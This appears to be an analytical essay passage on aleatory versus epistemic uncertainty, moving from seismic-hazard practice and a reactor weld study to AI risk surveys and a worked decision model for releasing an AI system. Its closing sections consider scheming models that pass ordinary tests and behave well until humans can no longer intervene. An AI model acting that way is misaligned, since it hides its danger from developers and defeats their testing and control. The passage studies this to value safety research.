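A bet on a fair coin that pays $12 for heads and costs $10 for tails is worth $1 on average. The uncertainty is entirely aleatory before the toss and becomes entirely epistemic once the coin has landed under somebody's hand, because the result is then fixed and the bettor just hasn't seen it. The bet is still worth $1. The National Academies panel used the coin as its "classic example" of a case where it should make no difference to a rational person whether the uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic.

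The panel applied the same reasoning to earthquakes. In the earlier illustration of its two models, the mean rate of strong shaking was 0.00048 a year whether the earthquakes were random or came from an uncertain fault, but the median was 0.00048 under one model and 0.0002 under the other. An owner who strengthens any building with a rate above 0.0003 would do so under both models if they went by the mean, but under only one if they went by the median.

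The panel therefore thought that decision makers could mostly do without the elaborate labelling that SSHAC asked for, since calculating the mean does not require it. It added that an analyst who uses only best-estimate models often gets close to the mean. That shortcut is much less safe for AI. In the three-theory case, the risk over ten critical tasks is 0.001% under the most credible theory, but the mean is 10.6%.

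Calculating that mean correctly also required knowing which draws the ten tasks had in common. An analyst who mislabels ignorance as randomness may miss such dependence, which Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, regard as the more important reason for distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty. So calculating the total can require the split, even if only the total matters afterwards.

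Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen also call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. This test shows a developer where research could help, but it can conflict with their point about dependence. If a developer sees no way to find out whether a model is a schemer, that uncertainty counts as aleatory under the test, even though every copy of the model and every task still shares it. It is safer to record both whether anyone could reduce an uncertainty and which events share it.

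### When the estimate may move

The landed coin differs from the untossed one only in having a result that somebody could look at. A bettor who looked first would take the bet only on heads and would gain $6 on average instead of $1, so looking is worth up to $5.

The panel made a similar exception for seismic hazard, based on a 1995 study by Veneziano. If the mean hazard will stay about the same over a project's life, the owner should decide on the present mean alone. If it may change, the owner should also consider the possible changes. The relevant uncertainty is the part of the total that new evidence could explain in that time, which may be much less than today's epistemic uncertainty.

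The panel's example was retrofitting, which means strengthening a finished building. In a version with invented figures, an owner can build to an ordinary standard for $10 million or to a stronger one for $12 million. The present estimate of the hazard permits the ordinary standard, but if a later estimate exceeds the regulator's limit, the owner will have to strengthen the building for another $15 million. If the chance of that is 20%, the ordinary building costs 10 + 0.2 × 15 = $13 million on average, so the stronger one is the better choice. The stronger building is cheaper on average whenever the chance is above 2/15, or about 13%. The possibility that the estimate will fall does not offset this risk, because the owner gains little from learning that the building is stronger than necessary.

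Two sites with identical hazard curves could therefore need different buildings if geologists are about to study the fault near one of them. The panel did not recommend calculating how the estimate might change in the future, even for critical facilities, because that would take a more sophisticated analysis than SSHAC's. As a rough substitute, it suggested showing the decision maker each expert's own mean hazard. If these means differ widely, the community's mean may change a lot as evidence comes in. Unlike fractiles, the experts' means do not depend on how each expert divides the uncertainty into aleatory and epistemic parts.

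The panel admitted that this substitute assumes the evidence will eventually prove one of the present experts right. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because the experts surveyed about emergent misalignment failed to predict it. The range of researchers' current estimates could therefore easily be too narrow to show how far the estimate might move.

### The mean and the fractiles

Seismic-hazard studies commonly publish the mean, the median and several fractiles, as Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues describe in *Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies*. Users have to choose among them, and seismologists argued over the choice in 2005. Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer favoured fractiles, arguing that a few extreme branches of the logic tree can control the mean at very low rates, and that the branch weights express the relative merit of models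 and are not true probabilities. Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro defended the mean as the right input for decisions that weigh losses by their probability. Roger Musson also opposed fractiles.

The worry about extreme branches is reasonable, since one model with a weight of 0.3 contributed 78% of the mean rate at 0.8 g in the three-model example. But choosing a fractile does not avoid the problem with the weights, because the analyst needs the same weights to calculate the fractile. If the weights are not probabilities, nobody can claim 84% confidence in the 84th fractile either.

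Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, discusses whether the weights are probabilities. Critics had objected, as described earlier, that the branches are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. Musson answers that this is a problem only for someone who thinks a branch represents a model as being "true". Someone who puts weights on theories of learned goals, none of which is likely to be exactly right, could make the same defence. The weights would then have to mean something other than the probability that a theory is true, such as the probability that it predicts the behaviour in question better than its rivals do.

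Engineers usually start from a return period and want to know how strongly the ground will shake. *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2008) suggests that it may be more rational for them to average the shaking across branches at that return period than to average the rates and then read off the shaking. In the three-model example, averaging the shaking gives 0.43 g for a return period of 1,000 years and 1.28 g for 100,000 years, while averaging the rates gives 0.47 g and 1.57 g. Averaging the shaking gives the most pessimistic branch less influence. But an analyst who treated the differences between the three models as aleatory would have only one curve, and both methods would then give 0.47 g and 1.57 g. The suggested method therefore makes the result depend again on whether the differences are labelled aleatory or epistemic, though less than a fractile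 does.

Fractiles are a particularly bad guide when a theory with a small weight predicts disaster. After training, the 80th fractile of the ten-task risk in the three-theory case was 0.001%. A developer who acted on that figure would release a system that had a 10% chance of failing at every critical task.

### Reclassifying the uncertainty about a weld

Some engineers accept that the labels are ambiguous but expect the ambiguity not to affect practical conclusions. Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012) tested this in *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, using a model of a weld in a nuclear reactor. The weld joins two metals in a pipe leading to the pressurizer, which controls the pressure of the cooling water. Over decades, cracks can start at the inner surface and grow outward. The model predicts when a crack starts, how deep it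 is after 60 years and at what pressure the weld would then fail.

The inputs to these equations are uncertain, and it is often unclear whether to classify them as aleatory or epistemic. The stress that welding leaves in the metal, for instance, varies between welds, but any one weld has a definite stress that nobody has measured. Unwin and colleagues ran the calculation with seven different classifications of the same inputs. In one case nearly all the inputs were aleatory, in another nearly all were epistemic, and in others only one or two were epistemic. An eighth case made the shapes of two aleatory distributions uncertain, which changed the inputs slightly. Each run drew 3,000 sets of epistemic values and, for each of these, 3,000 sets of aleatory values, giving nine million failure pressures.

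When Unwin and colleagues pooled all nine million failure pressures, the distributions were virtually identical in every case. About 17% of the pressures were zero, meaning a crack had gone right through the wall. They then averaged the failure pressures within each epistemic draw and used the average that 95% of the draws exceeded as a conservative value. This value differed by more than 30 megapascals (MPa) between cases, about twice the pipe's operating pressure of 15.5 MPa.

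This can happen with a simpler weld whose failure pressure follows a bell curve with a mean of 60 MPa and a standard deviation of 20 MPa. If all the variation is aleatory, every epistemic draw has an average of 60 MPa, so the conservative value is 60 MPa. If all of it is epistemic, the conservative value is 60 − 1.645 × 20, or 27 MPa. The chance that the weld fails at any given pressure is the same in both cases.

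Unwin and colleagues conclude that if analysts keep the distinction, the findings of studies like this one will probably no longer hold if the uncertainties are reclassified, so engineers need a more defensible way to classify them. They tested only one simplified model, and they often assumed a range of plus or minus 10% when the literature gave no information about an input's uncertainty. But the conservative value changed for a mathematical reason that does not depend on those ranges.

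The identical pooled results support the panel's advice for someone deciding about one weld, but the owner of 100 such welds also needs to know where the 17% comes from. If it comes from differences between welds, about 17 of them will crack through. If it comes from ignorance about something that all the welds share, there is a 17% chance that all 100 will. The expected number is the same, but the owner might be able to repair 17 welds, but not 100, during normal maintenance.

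### A survey of AI risk

In 2022, a health economist argued in an entry to an AI essay contest that average estimates of the risk of catastrophe are misleading. The essay started from a model by Joe Carlsmith that breaks a catastrophe into six steps, each with a probability conditional on the earlier ones. The steps run from strong incentives to build capable AI agents, through the difficulty of making them safe, to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts, gave a probability for each step. Multiplying the typical answers gave an 18.7% risk of a catastrophe caused by an AI system out of human control.

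The essayist then simulated the calculation 5,000 times. Each time, the computer picked one respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, and multiplied the six answers. The results were lopsided, because a low answer can lower the product by a larger factor than a high answer can raise it. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one of them is 10% instead, the product falls to 0.8%, and changing another to 100% raises it only to 1.3%.

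Slightly over half of the simulated risks were below 3%, so the essayist concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. The headline estimate was 1.6%, while the ordinary average of the same simulations was 9.65%. The headline figure is the geometric mean of odds, calculated by converting each simulated probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiplying the n odds together, taking the nth root and converting the result back to a probability.

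Commenters objected that a geometric mean is the wrong way to average over worlds we might live in. One imagined a bet that we win only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2% of the time or one that lands heads 98% of the time. The chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, and a bettor should act on the average, 25%. At 25%, a bet that pays $80 for a win and loses $20 otherwise is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, at which the bettor would refuse the bet. The same problem appears in the essay's own figures, where about 5% of the simulated worlds had a risk of at least 50%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, more than the headline estimate of 1.6%.

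The essayist replied that the choice of average mattered less than the shape of the distribution. That shape depends on treating the answers to different steps as independent. A commenter gave the example of Aida, who answers 10% at each of the six steps, and Bjorn, who answers 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average to 47%. Mixing their answers at random, as the simulation does, lowers the average to 2.6%, and most of the simulated worlds are ones neither believes in. In the real survey, multiplying each person's own answers gave an average of 17.3% and a geometric mean of 2.3%. The essayist found little correlation between answers to different steps and estimated that mixing might have cut the result by about half.

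Other checks weakened the claim that the risk is probably below 3%. In simulations based on the self-described experts' answers, only 35% to 40% of worlds had a risk below that level. When the essayist dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

The structure of the model matters at least as much. In Carlsmith's model, six things must go wrong for catastrophe to happen, and multiplying six uncertain probabilities tends to give a small one. The same arithmetic would make survival improbable in a model where catastrophe is the default and six things must go right to prevent it. If every answer averages 50%, the simulated risk of catastrophe averages 1.6% in the first model and 98.4% in the second. One commenter thought the second estimate would be just as bad as the first. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a related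 criticism of another model of AI catastrophe, which treats humanity's protections as layers. He argues that, because of how the layers relate to one another, someone with no reason to favour one outcome over another should give catastrophe a higher probability than a first calculation suggests.

It is also unclear what the simulated worlds are. The survey asked for single probabilities, so the spread comes from disagreement between people, not from any one person's doubt. Someone who thinks a coin toss in 2040 will settle humanity's fate and someone who thinks the problem is either trivial or hopeless might both answer 50%. A commenter pointed out that we can describe the same 10% risk as an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%. The share of worlds with a risk below 3% is zero in the first description, half in the second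 and 90% in the third. The claim that we probably live in a low-risk world is about a median, and it depends on an arbitrary choice, as the panel's fractiles did.

The essayist's best defence was the example of a house that has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder tells the owner that houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% chance, and all the others 1%. For the average to be 10%, the probability that Smith did the wiring must be about 18%. The owner should now find out who did it, and then either replace the wiring or stop worrying. The division into worlds is useful here because the worlds differ in a fact that the owner can discover. The objections weaken the essay's headline figure more than its practical advice, which was to spend more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low. The essay singled out the question of whether people could contain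 a misbehaving AI system.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* also recommends stating uncertainty about AI risk as explicit probability distributions, and discusses Carlsmith's model. It cites a dispute in California in which a shared model turned the discussion to specific assumptions, after which 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on one plan. This is evidence that a model can help people find where they disagree, which it can do even if its output is inaccurate.

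In a follow-up essay, the economist kept the survey but changed the structure of the model. Carlsmith's steps have no dates, but a catastrophe can only happen if it comes before another disaster and before somebody works out how to make AI systems safe. The new model drew dates for all three events at random from the survey answers and checked which came first. The typical respondent expected the solution in 2060, a few years after the catastrophe, but about a fifth expected it before. Allowing for this spread reduced the risk of an out-of-control catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%, though some of that probability moved to other disasters such as nuclear war. The change in structure therefore reduced the mean by about a third without any new evidence, which relabelling uncertainty cannot do. The result depends on the assumption that a solution removes the danger completely.

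### One irreversible deployment

The panel's exception is relevant to a developer who could give a newly trained model permanent control of an important system. Count the benefit as 10 units if the model behaves and the loss as 100 if it does not. With a probability p that the model is dangerous, releasing it now is worth

10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p.

The expected value of release is positive when p is below 1/11, or 9.1%. If p is 5%, release is worth 4.5 units, whether the uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic. A developer who had to choose today between releasing the model and abandoning it should release it.

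Waiting to learn more is a third option, and its value does depend on the source of the 5%. The table gives three possible sources and the most each kind of study could add to the 4.5 units, before subtracting the study's cost.

| Source of the 5% risk | 1,000 ordinary tests | The same tests, with a retrained replacement if the model fails | An experiment that reveals which theory is true |
|---|---|---|---|
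| A chance event at the moment of handover | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One training run in 20 is bad, and a bad model fails 1% of ordinary tests | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| A 5% chance that training always produces schemers, which pass ordinary tests | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

In the first row there is nothing to discover, as with the untossed coin. In the second row, a bad model has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing 1,000 tests. The developer can therefore release only good models, which is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 units instead of 4.5. Replacing a model that fails recovers most of the remaining 0.5, but the developer would have to test the replacement too, because it has the same 5% chance of being bad.

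In the last row, both schemers and safe models would pass, so no number of ordinary tests can move the probability from 5%. Retraining with the same recipe does not help either, because if the true theory is that training always produces schemers, the new model will be one too. A different recipe might avoid the problem, but the developer would need to know which theory was true to choose one with confidence. Only experiments for which the theories predict different results would help, such as the realistic tests described earlier.

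A real experiment would be less than perfect. If it catches a dangerous model with probability d and raises a false alarm about a safe one with probability f, and the developer abandons the model after any alarm, it adds

100pd − 10(1 − p)f

to the value of releasing now. With p = 5%, an experiment that catches half of the schemers and never raises a false alarm is worth 2.5 units. With false alarms for 10% of safe models, it is worth 1.55. With false alarms for 30%, the formula turns negative. An alarm would then only raise the probability of danger to 8.1%, which is below the threshold, so the developer should release the model anyway and the experiment is worth nothing.

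If each month of delay loses half a unit, a study worth 1.55 units is justified if it takes two months but not if it takes six. Research may also fail to produce a usable experiment, and with a one in five chance of success the same study is worth 0.31 units, less than the loss from a single month of delay. The value of research also depends on p, the weight given to the dangerous theory. Perfect knowledge is worth 1 unit if p is 1%, and its value peaks at 9.1 units when p is at the threshold, where the decision is closest. Above the threshold the value falls, to 8 units at 20%, because the developer would not release the model without the research.

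The developer cannot expect research to lower the estimate on average. The experiment that catches half of the schemers and raises no false alarms has a 2.5% chance of raising the estimate to 100% and a 97.5% chance of lowering it to 2.6%, which averages to the original 5%. A developer who is certain that the model will pass would learn nothing from the experiment.

Waiting is worth much less if the developer can undo the release. If engineers could take back control early enough to limit the loss to 20 units, releasing now would be worth 8.5, and even perfect knowledge would add only 1. But this assumes that they would notice a dangerous model while they could still intervene, and a scheming model has a reason to behave well until they can't.

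Waiting is also worth less if a rival might release an equally dangerous system in the meantime. If the chance of that is 50%, perfect knowledge is worth 2.5 units instead of 5.

Higher stakes make weak experiments useless. If the loss is 10,000 units instead of 100, the developer should release the model only if p is below 0.1%. Since p is 5%, the developer should not release it yet. Perfect knowledge would be worth 9.5 units because it would let the developer release the model if it is safe. The experiment that catches half of the schemers would be worth nothing, because a model that passed would still have a 2.6% chance of being dangerous. Even with no false alarms, an experiment would have to catch more than 98% of schemers before a pass could justify release.
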